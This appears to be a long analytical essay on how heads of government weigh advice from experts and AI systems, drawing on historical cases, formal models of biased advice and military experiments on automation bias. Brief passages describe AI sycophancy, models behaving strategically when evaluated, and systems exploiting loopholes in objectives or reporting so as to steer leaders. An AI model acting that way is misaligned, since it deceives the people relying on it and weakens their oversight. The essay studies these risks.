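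Lindemann had also done more than most to expose the bombers' failures. In 1941 David Butt, a civil servant in his office, studied photographs taken during night raids. He found that of the crews who believed they had attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. Churchill was shaken and warned the head of the air force against expecting too much from bombing. His trusted adviser had therefore given him some protection against bad estimates.

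Tizard was not always right either. In June 1940 the scientist R. V. Jones told Churchill and his advisers that German bombers were following radio beams to British targets. Tizard was sceptical, but Lindemann had come to agree with Jones. That night a British aircraft searched for the beams and found them. Because Churchill could send an aircraft to check, he didn't have to decide which scientist to believe. In 1942 the only comparable way to test Lindemann's estimate was to carry out the bombing campaign.

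### Reagan and the X-ray laser

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a research programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. One candidate was the X-ray laser, a project at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. A nuclear bomb would explode in space, and its radiation would heat thin rods, each aimed at a different missile. The rods would emit intense beams of X-rays in the instant before the explosion destroyed them.

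The laser's best-known supporter was Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and promoted the idea to Reagan in person. In December 1983, after an underground test, Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the laser was ready to move from basic science to engineering. A year later, shortly before arms talks with the Soviet Union, he told the negotiator Paul Nitze that a device the size of an executive desk might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force.

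Roy Woodruff ran Livermore's weapons programme, including the laser. He thought Teller was badly overstating the test results, and drafted letters to Keyworth and later to Nitze to correct the record. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, refused to send them. Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985, and the dispute became public two years later.

Reagan had the authority to fund the laser, cancel it or bargain it away. But to judge Teller's claims, he would have needed to interpret secret measurements of a beam that lasted a tiny fraction of a second. Woodruff could interpret them, but his letters had to pass through a director whose laboratory stood to gain from the project. Although Keyworth was a physicist with access to the president, he owed his job partly to Teller's recommendation, which made him a doubtful independent check on Teller.

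Some of the most useful criticism came from scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore's rival and the other main weapons laboratory. They argued that Livermore's instruments made the beam look brighter than it was, and later tests with better instruments confirmed this. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society with access to secret research reported that much of the laser's basic physics still needed confirmation. The government eventually abandoned the project without building a weapon.

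In a 1988 report on the dispute, the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, did not uphold the charge that Teller had misled the government. It reported that other Livermore officials, including Woodruff himself, had made broadly similar statements about the laser's promise. William Broad's *Teller's War* (1992) is much more sympathetic to Woodruff. It's also unclear how much Teller influenced Reagan's main decision. Reagan had wanted a defence against missiles for years, and the Joint Chiefs had encouraged him shortly before the announcement. The blocked letters are more relevant to what the president's negotiators believed they could trade.

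### Locks on nuclear weapons

In all these cases the leader needed to know more about a tool or a plan. Another approach is to build the tool so that it won't work without the leader's permission. For example, a *permissive action link* is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code.

The idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons gained support after members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960. They saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready for take-off, sometimes with only one American sentry to stop an allied pilot from leaving without permission. The president had clear legal authority over those bombs, but his practical control at the bases was rather weak. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. In later designs, entering a few wrong codes disables the weapon, and the lock is so deep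 inside that anyone trying to bypass it would probably ruin the weapon.

These locks work well even if the president knows nothing about how they are made, because the rule they enforce is simple. The weapon must not arm without a code, and engineers can check that it doesn't. Several nuclear powers' current commitments to keep humans in control also focus on the decision to use the weapons.

Locks on nuclear weapons depend on the people who manage the codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the lock codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they would never delay a launch. The air force has denied this. Presidents had also given some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, and a lock cannot keep the decision with a president who has already authorized others to make it.

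More importantly, a permissive action link controls whether a weapon can go off but doesn't affect where it is aimed. Kennedy could have had a perfect lock on every American weapon in 1962, and the plan would still have assigned dozens of them to Moscow. The leader in the missile-defence example could insist on a lock that stops a rogue officer from launching the interceptors, but it would not make the border town any safer.

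### What helped, and where AI is different

The most effective remedy in these cases was a second expert who could see the details and had the leader's backing. Kistiakowsky found serious faults in the war plan during a short visit, but he arrived just before its approval and soon left office with Eisenhower. Miller's group had more time and could write new instructions as well as criticise the old ones. Tizard and Woodruff were able critics, but each had to get past the person or institution he was criticising.

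These cases are a biased sample, because people remember them for what went wrong and historians rarely write about a leader who trusted a good adviser and got a good result. The cases therefore can't show how often leaders should overrule their experts, but they do show that a leader can go for years without learning that an order has had little effect.

Strategic Air Command turned presidents' broad aims into target lists and percentages, much as an advisory AI turns an aim into a program. Presidents then had to choose from the options the command had prepared. Formal models of biased advice help explain why preparing the options gives an adviser so much power. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical automated system that handles every step from collecting sensor data to making a confident recommendation. A leader would still make the decision, but with no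 other information. Kennedy, by contrast, could also consult Kaysen, McNamara and service chiefs who disagreed with one another.

Much of what helped earlier leaders depended on rivalries between institutions. The navy investigated the air force's computers because it was losing an argument with the air force, and Los Alamos had a strong reason to examine Livermore's instruments closely. Copies of an AI would have no such motive when reviewing that AI's design, but a government could assign a separate team, with a different model, to look for mistakes.

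The leader may also not realise that there is anything to investigate. Eisenhower knew who had written the war plan and could send someone to Nebraska to examine it. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI in ordinary intelligence and weapons systems may shape what nuclear decision-makers believe without their knowing it. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

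The comparison between nuclear plans and AI designs is weakest on whether people can understand them. Secrecy was the main obstacle in the nuclear case, and a president could remove it with a letter. Once Kistiakowsky and Butler saw the plan, they could understand it, because people had written it using methods that other people knew. Full access to an AI's design may not be enough if nobody can understand it. Butler could also spend three years on his targets because the plan changed slowly, whereas an advisory AI can revise a design overnight.

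But this speed could also help a leader. The planners needed eight months to prepare SIOP-63, and in 1973 a general told Kissinger that new options might take two years. An advisory AI might have drafted a plan that spared China while Shoup and Power were still arguing about it. That would have taken away one of the planners' best excuses, but someone would still have had to check that the new plan spared China.

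## Why does power pass to whoever designs the options?

Early in the twentieth century the German sociologist Max Weber compared a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert. He thought this was as true of parliaments and elected presidents as of kings. Officials don't own the offices or equipment they use, but they know the business and the master doesn't.

Strategic Air Command's war planners fit this description well. But Weber's remark leaves open how much power passes to the expert, and how much a leader should mind. Economists and political scientists have since studied both questions with simple mathematical models. These were mostly meant for companies, voters and financial advisers, so some of the results may not apply to an AI.

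### The right to decide and the power to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole start from Weber's idea and contrast formal authority with *real authority*, the effective power over decisions, which tends to go to whoever has the information.

In one model, a leader and an adviser face several possible projects that look alike until someone studies them. At least one would be a disaster, so an uninformed leader won't pick one at random. The leader learns what every project would bring with probability *p*, and the adviser with probability *q*. If the leader learns this, they pick the best project. Otherwise, they approve whatever an informed adviser proposes, because the proposal is on average better than doing nothing. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead.

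Suppose the leader manages to study the options 5 percent of the time and the adviser 90 percent. The leader's choice then prevails in 5 percent of cases and the adviser's in 85.5 percent (0.95 × 0.9), even though the leader could legally have overruled every one of the adviser's proposals.

How much this matters depends on *congruence*, or how far the option an adviser prefers also serves the leader's aims. If the leader's best option brings the leader a benefit of 1, the adviser's favourite brings a benefit of α on average, where α is the congruence. Before subtracting the cost of studying the options, the leader can expect

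*U* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × α

This comes to 0.734 at a congruence of 0.8, but 0.307 at a congruence of 0.3. A leader with the less congruent adviser could make up the difference by studying harder, but would have to master the options about 64 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

In the same model, if the leader gave the adviser the legal right to decide and both still knew as much as before, the leader would lose *pq*(1 − α), or 0.009 at a congruence of 0.8 and about 0.03 at 0.3. The right to overrule the adviser matters only when both know the options and disagree, which is rare when the leader knows them only 5 percent of the time.

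A good adviser also gives the leader less reason to study the options. The benefit of studying them more often is proportional to 1 − *q*α, which is 0.73 with the less congruent adviser and 0.28 with the more congruent one. It would fall to 0.2 if the more congruent adviser became infallible. A busy leader may therefore reasonably stop studying the options, and would then be unlikely to notice if the adviser's congruence changed.

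Advisers may prefer to keep the options hard for the leader to study. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser can make the options easier to study, but the leader will then choose more often. An adviser who knows the options 90 percent of the time will help only if the leader's favourite project gives the adviser more than 90 percent of the benefit that the adviser's own favourite would. The war planners who kept parts of the nuclear plan from Kissinger acted much as the model predicts.

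Lack of time has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to approve a document if they get involved only after it arrives. A head of government who first learns of the interceptor program from a two-page summary is in the same position.

In the model, an uninformed leader still has one useful power. If some of the projects would do harm, the leader can refuse to approve anything until the adviser has ruled those out. This works if the information is "hard", meaning that the leader can easily check it once the adviser hands it over. For example, a leader could refuse to sign without evidence that the interceptor program never fires at airliners. If the information is "soft", the adviser can only offer an assurance, which the leader has to take on trust.

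### What a biased adviser can credibly say

A leader who can't study the options might still learn something by asking the adviser about them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a better-informed adviser with different aims can credibly tell a decision-maker when lying carries no direct penalty and nobody can check the adviser's claims.

Suppose the leader must decide how many interceptors to buy. The right number depends on the neighbour's plans and lies between 1,000 and 2,000. Only the adviser knows it, and the leader considers every number in that range equally likely. On a scale where 0 stands for 1,000 interceptors and 1 for 2,000, the right number is *x* and the number bought is *a*. The leader's loss is (*a* − *x*)², so a miss of 100 is four times as bad as a miss of 50. The adviser wants *x* + *b* instead of *x*, where *b* is the adviser's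 bias, which both sides know. A bias of 0.05 means the adviser always wants 50 more interceptors than the leader would.

The leader can't take the adviser's word for an exact figure. An adviser who knew that the right number was 1,400 would say 1,450. A leader who expected this would subtract 50, so the adviser would say 1,500, and so on. A vague answer can be believable because, if the adviser can only say "low", "medium" or "high", even a small exaggeration means moving up a whole grade, which may lead the leader to buy far more than the adviser wants.

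For the grades to be credible, an adviser at the border between two of them must be indifferent between naming the lower and the upper one. The leader responds to each grade by buying the number in the middle of it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes for a course at MIT, shows that this determines where the borders lie. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the cut-offs in rising order, then

*x*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₋₁ + 4*b*

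So each grade is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. At a bias of 0.05, the extra width is 0.2. With three grades, the widths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, and the cut-offs are 0.133 and 0.467, or 1,133 and 1,467 interceptors. A fourth grade won't fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other three would need widths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2 when the whole range is 1.

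The adviser's statements are most precise when they go against the adviser's bias. "Low" narrows the answer to a range of 133 interceptors, while "high" leaves a range of 533. At a bias of 0.25 or more, there isn't room for even two grades, because the second would have to be wider than the first by at least the whole range. Nothing the adviser says is then credible.

In a sense, this hurts honest advisers too. Wolitzky points out that in this version of the model, both sides do better when the advice is more informative. The adviser would like to be more precise but has no way to make the leader believe more precise advice.

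### Giving the decision away

If the adviser knows far more than it can tell the leader, the leader might do better to let the adviser decide. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000), written with the regulation of financial advisers in mind, compares the possibilities in this case. The table gives the results at a bias of 0.05. The last column is the square root of the expected loss, converted back into interceptors, and roughly shows the size of a typical mistake.

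| What the leader does | Expected loss | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decides without advice | 0.0833 | 289 interceptors |
| Listens to the adviser, then decides | 0.0159 | 126 interceptors |
| Lets the adviser decide | 0.0025 | 50 interceptors |
| Lets the adviser decide, up to a limit of 1,950 | 0.0023 | 48 interceptors |

If the adviser decides, they will always buy 50 interceptors too many, but they will use everything they know. If the leader listens and then decides, the leader will correct for the bias, but the adviser expects this and so gives vague advice. A rational leader who knows that the bias is small therefore lets the adviser decide.

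*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that this holds well beyond the example. A leader should hand over the decision unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the leader's own uncertainty. In Ottaviani's version, the limit is a bias of about 0.289. Between 0.25 and 0.289, the adviser can't say anything believable, but the leader still does better by letting the adviser decide than by buying 1,500.

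*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people behaved somewhat differently from what theory predicts. A manager could either listen to a better-informed worker or let the worker choose among three projects. The two agreed about the best project except in one situation, and the experimenters varied how likely that situation was. Managers often kept the decision for themselves, and they were not significantly more likely to delegate when conflict was less likely. Keeping the decision hurt managers less than theory suggests, because workers almost always told the truth when interests coincided and distorted it mainly when they conflicted. When managers did delegate, they ruled out more projects as the risk of conflict rose.

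The small numbers in the table measure how good the outcome is, not how much control the leader has. In the model, *x* depends on what the neighbour is planning. Suppose the leader comes to want fewer interceptors for a political reason, such as the neighbour's alarm at the purchase. An adviser with full power to decide will still buy 50 more than the military situation requires. The leader may be better off than under any other arrangement and still fail the counterfactual test, because the purchase would not have changed to match what the leader wanted.

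Heads of government usually can't legally transfer a decision like this to an adviser, and an advisory AI has no legal power to receive it. But they can transfer it in practice by signing whatever the adviser sends them. Ottaviani treats a client who follows advice literally as equivalent to one who has formally delegated. The leader keeps legal authority over the decision, but the outcome is the same as if they had given it away.

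### Take it or leave it

So far the adviser's power has come from knowing more than the leader. In 1978 the political scientists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed that someone who controls the proposal can have great power even if everybody knows everything. They studied officials who propose a level of public spending for voters to accept or reject. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fixed fallback level.

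Suppose the country has 1,000 interceptors, the leader wants 1,400, and the officials who write the proposal want as many as they can get. If the leader can only say yes or no, the officials should propose 1,800. That is as far from 1,400 as the present stock is, so the leader has no reason to refuse, and would prefer 1,799 to keeping the present stock. In general, if the leader's ideal is *m* and refusing leaves a fallback of *r*, with *r* below *m*, the officials can get up to 2*m* − *r*. A worse fallback lets them get more, so if the country had only 800 interceptors, they could get 2,000. The officials can do this without lying, even if the leader knows exactly what the proposal would buy.

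The interceptor program works the same way. A leader who thinks the capital matters 10 times as much as the border town wants a split defence, with an expected loss of 0.6. The program, with *V* fixed at 40, sends all three interceptors to the capital, which gives an expected loss of 1.08 by the leader's own values. But with no program, both missiles get through and the loss is 11. So even a leader who knew about *V* would be right to sign, unless they could get the program changed in time.

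Advice is also less useful when the leader can only approve or reject a design. *Accept or Reject* models this kind of decision and finds that when the leader has no information of their own, listening to the adviser leads to the same outcome as handing over the decision. The adviser recommends some bad projects along with the good ones, and the leader approves them all because enough of them are good. The leader approves more bad projects when the adviser is more biased.

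A leader's power to refuse might still discourage bad proposals, but researchers disagree about how often it does. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the leader worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* replies that a veto can be better at any level of conflict if it leads the adviser to drop poor proposals they would otherwise carry out, and if such proposals are common enough. In the missile-defence case, whether a veto discourages bad proposals seems to depend on whether anyone expects the leader to spot a poor program and refuse it.

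### Does an AI behave like these advisers?

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the leader knows the adviser's bias. A general's loyalty to the air force is easy to guess, but an AI's leanings may be unknown even to the company that trained it, and they can differ from one subject to the next. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof stress that Dessein's case for delegation relies on the bias being commonly known. If the leader doesn't know how far the adviser's aims diverge, or in which direction, either taking advice or delegating can turn out better.

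A small chance of a large bias can matter more than the most likely bias. Suppose the leader is 90 percent sure that the AI's bias is 0.05, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1, which would make the AI buy 1,000 interceptors too many. The expected loss from letting the AI decide is 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.102. That is about 40 times the loss in the table, and worse than ignoring the AI.

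It's also unclear whether an AI has aims like those of the human adviser in these models, who wants something, predicts how the leader will react and words the advice accordingly. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although experiments have shown some models behaving strategically when evaluated. They worry more about developers who give a system an incomplete objective, and about systems that find loopholes in it. An AI's advice could then lean consistently in one direction even if the AI never predicts the leader's response.

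If an AI always recommended 50 interceptors too many and didn't adjust when people corrected for it, a leader could subtract 50 and have the exact answer. A human adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model would adjust, so the leader couldn't correct the advice this way. But subtracting works only if the AI's error is stable, and a chatbot's answers can vary from one attempt to the next and with the views of the person asking. A leader who already favours 1,800 interceptors may get 1,800 back, so there is no fixed number to subtract.

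If an AI is strategic, a large audience could leave its more trusting users worse off. Ottaviani considers an adviser who can't tell which clients take advice literally. If half of them do, an adviser with a bias of 0.05 can exaggerate by 0.1. The sceptical clients subtract the exaggeration and learn the truth, while the trusting ones buy 100 interceptors too many. Their loss is 0.01, four times what it would be if all clients were trusting.

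*Advice and Competence* (2025) describes a wide range of circumstances in which an adviser's competence is in tension with the quality of the advice a leader can expect. A more capable model might find a better defence than any official could, but its users can't conclude from its ability that its advice will be better for them.

A leader may have an advantage with an AI adviser over a human one because an AI can be retrained. Aghion and Tirole take congruence as given, but note that an organisation could raise it through recruitment, training or rules. Changing a human adviser's outlook takes years, if it works at all, while a developer can retrain a model much faster. Given how much the leader gains when congruence rises from 0.3 to 0.8, retraining could help the leader more than any amount of extra study. But the developer usually does the retraining, rather than the leader. A new version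 may also have different leanings, so what the leader learned about the old version may no longer apply.

Whoever trains the model can also fix in advance how it reports, which a human adviser usually can't do convincingly. Wolitzky gives an example of how valuable this can be. Suppose one of two programmes is right for the country, each is equally likely to be the right one, and the leader will approve a programme only if at least 75 percent sure of it. The adviser's side prefers the larger programme, so it sets up the adviser to recommend that programme whenever it is right and one time in three when it is wrong. The leader knows this rule and acts rationally. A recommendation of the larger programme is correct exactly 75 percent of the time, so the leader approves it. As a result, the leader approves the larger programme two times out of three, though it is right only half the time, and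 gets a third of the benefit that honest advice would have brought.

Perhaps the worst mismatch between the models and the missile-defence case is that the AI also designs the tool. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the leader doesn't know how many interceptors are needed, but if the leader orders 1,400, an official can count them when they arrive. A leader who approves an AI's program may not know what they have approved. If the same AI also produced the simulated attacks and the summary, information that looks verifiable may not be.

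An adviser who wants the leader to buy one of two things, but doesn't care which, can still be believed about which is better. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. Saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer also benefits. Similarly, an AI that leaned towards getting any of its designs approved might be a poor guide to whether either of two programs was good enough, but a decent guide to which was better. Wolitzky is unsure how robust this result is, because even a slight preference for one of the goods could determine what the seller says.

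### What a leader can still do

In most of these models the leader is rather passive. A real head of government can make rules before the adviser starts work, dismiss the adviser, and set the agenda.

A rule limiting the adviser's choices can greatly reduce the leader's expected loss. In the interceptor purchase, the best rule when the bias is known to be 0.05 is to let the adviser choose any number up to 1,950. This limit hardly improves on full delegation in that case, but it helps much more when the bias is uncertain. With a 10 percent chance that the bias is 1, it cuts the expected loss from 0.102 to about 0.031, well below the loss from ignoring the adviser. The leader has to choose a sensible limit and stick to it, but doesn't need to know the right number of interceptors or which kind of adviser they have.

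A leader can raise congruence directly by replacing the adviser. By Aghion and Tirole's formula, moving from a congruence of 0.3 to 0.8 is worth about 0.43 to the leader, so replacement makes sense if the losses from switching are smaller than that. Those losses may be small when the contract is new, but they could be very large after several years, when the old program is gone and no official remembers how to run the defence without the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone doesn't amount to a permanent loss of human influence, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They are right, but a leader has to pay to keep the alternatives ready, and the spending will look wasteful for as long as the AI performs well.

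The most direct answer to the problem Romer and Rosenthal describe is for the leader to control the agenda. The officials get 1,800 interceptors only because the leader can't propose 1,400. A leader who can send the proposal back with a different number gets 1,400. With an AI, the leader can ask for a program that always defends the town, or for five programs with different values of *V*, and might have them the next morning. Asking several advisers for competing proposals would further weaken any one adviser's control of the agenda.

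But the limit of 1,950 works because the leader knows that the decision is about a number of interceptors. To ask for a different *V*, the leader has to know that *V* exists. An official who reads the code might tell them. The AI might too, if someone thought to ask it which of its choices a head of government would want to make personally. The leader would still need a way to check whether the answer was complete.

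## How do people in command treat advice from a machine?

The models of biased advice mostly assume that a leader trusts an adviser exactly as much as the adviser deserves, but people often trust a machine too much or too little. Too much trust leads to automation bias, while too little leads to *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

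Air defence crews have both relied too much on automated systems and wrongly rejected their advice. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to errors in how the system identified aircraft, and partly to an established practice of relying on its automated settings. In 1988, the combat system of the American cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as an airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down, killing all 290 people on board.

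### Experiments with the public

Horowitz and Kahn ran their experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or the enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Half the recommendations, chosen at random, were wrong.

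People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after getting advice from an AI. The rate was 25 percent among people with a middling background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. But the figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Few of the 9,000 people had an expert's background in AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

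Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

Half of the AI's recommendations were wrong, so following it made sense only for someone who could tell when it was right. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI improved their answers with only about half of the changes it prompted, so they gained nothing from its advice. For those with the most background, nearly 70 percent of the changes were improvements. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, which is more useful than a general distrust of machines.

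### Experiments with soldiers

The newer experiments have tested people who may use such systems. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the rounds where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the public in 9 percent. Those totals include trials where the advice was correct. In trials where it was wrong, the figures were about 8 and 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as skill and age.

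The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the experimenters described it as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. The comparison isn't perfect, because the public did the task in 2022, when fewer people had used AI, and the cadets were much better at it in practice. Kahn and colleagues think military training probably helped, but they can't prove it.

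The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45 percent figure is probably too high. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations to reach it. More likely, the count includes cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

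Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from an AI system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The experiments showed no sign of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

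It's less clear whether the extra detail improved the decisions, since an explanation can also make a wrong target more convincing. Kahn and colleagues note that some kinds of explanation make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI.

When Schneier (2026) posted the Israeli study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*, one commenter asked whether soldiers behave differently when researchers are watching. Press reports had described operators in Gaza taking as little as 20 seconds to approve targets from Lavender, an Israeli AI system. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of hasty approvals were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the most important human decision was setting a threshold beforehand, like the percentages in the American nuclear war plan.

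In a smaller experiment, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 short videos of a stranger approaching with a gun, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some videos had labels like those an AI would produce, which could be right or wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees made the right decision. The experimenters had warned them that labels might be wrong, and the trainees could see the stranger for themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

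*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites a figure that is hard to reconcile with these results. It puts the rate at which people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones, at 60 to 80 percent. The rates among the cadets and the public were far lower. An experiment lasting a few minutes can't test Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's main concern, which is that officers who keep deferring to AI never develop their own judgement.

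Experts can also reject good advice because they can't see why it is good. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) gives the example of Ulysses Grant's 1863 plan to take Vicksburg by marching into enemy territory without supply lines. William Sherman, a very capable general, expected disaster, but the plan worked. A staff might reject a similar plan from an AI for Sherman's reasons. Still, the example is memorable because Grant won, and experts are often right to distrust plans that look reckless.

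### Time, rank and blame

Time pressure probably makes people check less. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference was due to time. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that a person who approves a machine's recommendations needs the time, information, attention and incentives to contest them. Without these, approval can become a rubber stamp when there is too much to review.

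A good record can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If only one design in 500 contains a serious fault, an official can spend years checking designs without finding anything, and may start to skim.

There is little evidence on the effect of rank. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which found only limited differences between ranks. Each officer rated their trust in several imaginary AI technologies, which differed in accuracy, human control, casualties and other respects. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59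 when the AI was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 when the system caused the most civilian deaths.

Lushenko applies these results to strategic decisions, but the officers were rating a new technology for the army to use in a large war. They also only reported how much they would trust it, and they may behave differently in a crisis.

Rank may matter more through its effect on subordinates. Lushenko points out that military leaders set the norms that determine whether the people below them adopt a technology. When a general tells reporters, as Taylor did, that he and a chatbot have become close, a junior officer may find it harder to question the chatbot's work.

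Responsibility can make people more careful, but sharing it with a machine may make them less so. Dobos and colleagues describe a worry called "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine because they will feel less guilty if things go wrong. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) extend this worry to decisions about whether to go to war. They argue that people mistake an AI's imitation of human reasoning for real judgement, which may tempt leaders to treat the AI as responsible for the decision. Their argument is about what could happen, and no experiment has tested it on heads of government.

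Fear of blame can also make officials too cautious. Kahn and colleagues note that people tend to condemn harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. An official may therefore expect more blame for approving a faulty interceptor program than for delaying a good one, even if missiles get through during the delay.

### An adviser that agrees with the leader

A chatbot may also make a leader more confident by agreeing with them. An AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user is called *sycophancy*. A chatbot can be sycophantic even if everything it writes is true, by mentioning more of the considerations on the user's side.

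Yarhi-Milo raises a similar concern in the essay published in Time in November 2026, that AI may present leaders' own assumptions to them as objective analysis. Leaders have always had flatterers, but most know that a flatterer wants something. A chatbot has no career to protect, so a leader may treat its agreement as an independent opinion.

Suppose the leader is 60 percent sure that the interceptor program is ready, and an honest adviser gets such questions right 80 percent of the time. If the adviser agrees, the leader should become about 86 percent sure. Now suppose the adviser simply agrees with the leader half the time and gives its honest opinion the other half. Its agreement should then raise the leader's confidence only to about 69 percent. A leader who doesn't know this will still go to 86 percent, and may sign off on the program.

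The sycophantic adviser disagrees only when it is giving its honest opinion, so its disagreement is just as informative as the honest adviser's. Disagreement from either should lower the leader's confidence to about 27 percent. The sycophantic adviser disagrees half as often, though, in 22 percent of cases instead of 44. The leader should therefore discount its agreement but take its objections seriously. Similarly, a biased adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model is most informative when speaking against their own bias.

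*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) gives some reason for optimism, based on an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including moral and strategic ones. The AI was measurably sycophantic and offered more considerations in favour of what people already leaned towards. Yet on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings. The useful information in its answers seems to have outweighed the flattery. The vast majority of experts surveyed had not predicted this shift, and making the AI more sycophantic weakened it.

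This is good evidence against the idea that a sycophantic AI must entrench its user's beliefs. But moving away from an initial leaning isn't always an improvement, and Schwardmann's participants had no staff who might shape the question to please them. The South Korean dispute over Lee Jae Myung's use of Gemini shows how a leader's wording could matter. Yarhi-Milo may still be right about a leader who asks leading questions and stops at the first agreeable answer.

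Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests that in a crisis, an AI assistant could help counter groupthink by attacking the strategy officials prefer or checking that they have considered the main alternatives, but recognises that AI could also make groupthink worse. The effect may depend on how leaders use the AI. A leader who asks for the best case against the interceptor program will probably learn more than one who asks whether the program is ready.

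### The strike on Minab

The American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the most prominent recent case of commanders using AI to choose targets at great speed. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps had used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 in the invasion of Iraq. In Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days.

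With Maven's help, the forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

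Each explanation would mean something different for human approval. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer who looked at the same record would probably have approved the strike too. This can happen without AI. Officials blamed outdated maps after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. If someone had warned that the site was a school, the warning didn't reach or persuade the right person. If officers accepted the target because Maven recommended it, despite having information that should have made them doubt it, that would be automation bias.

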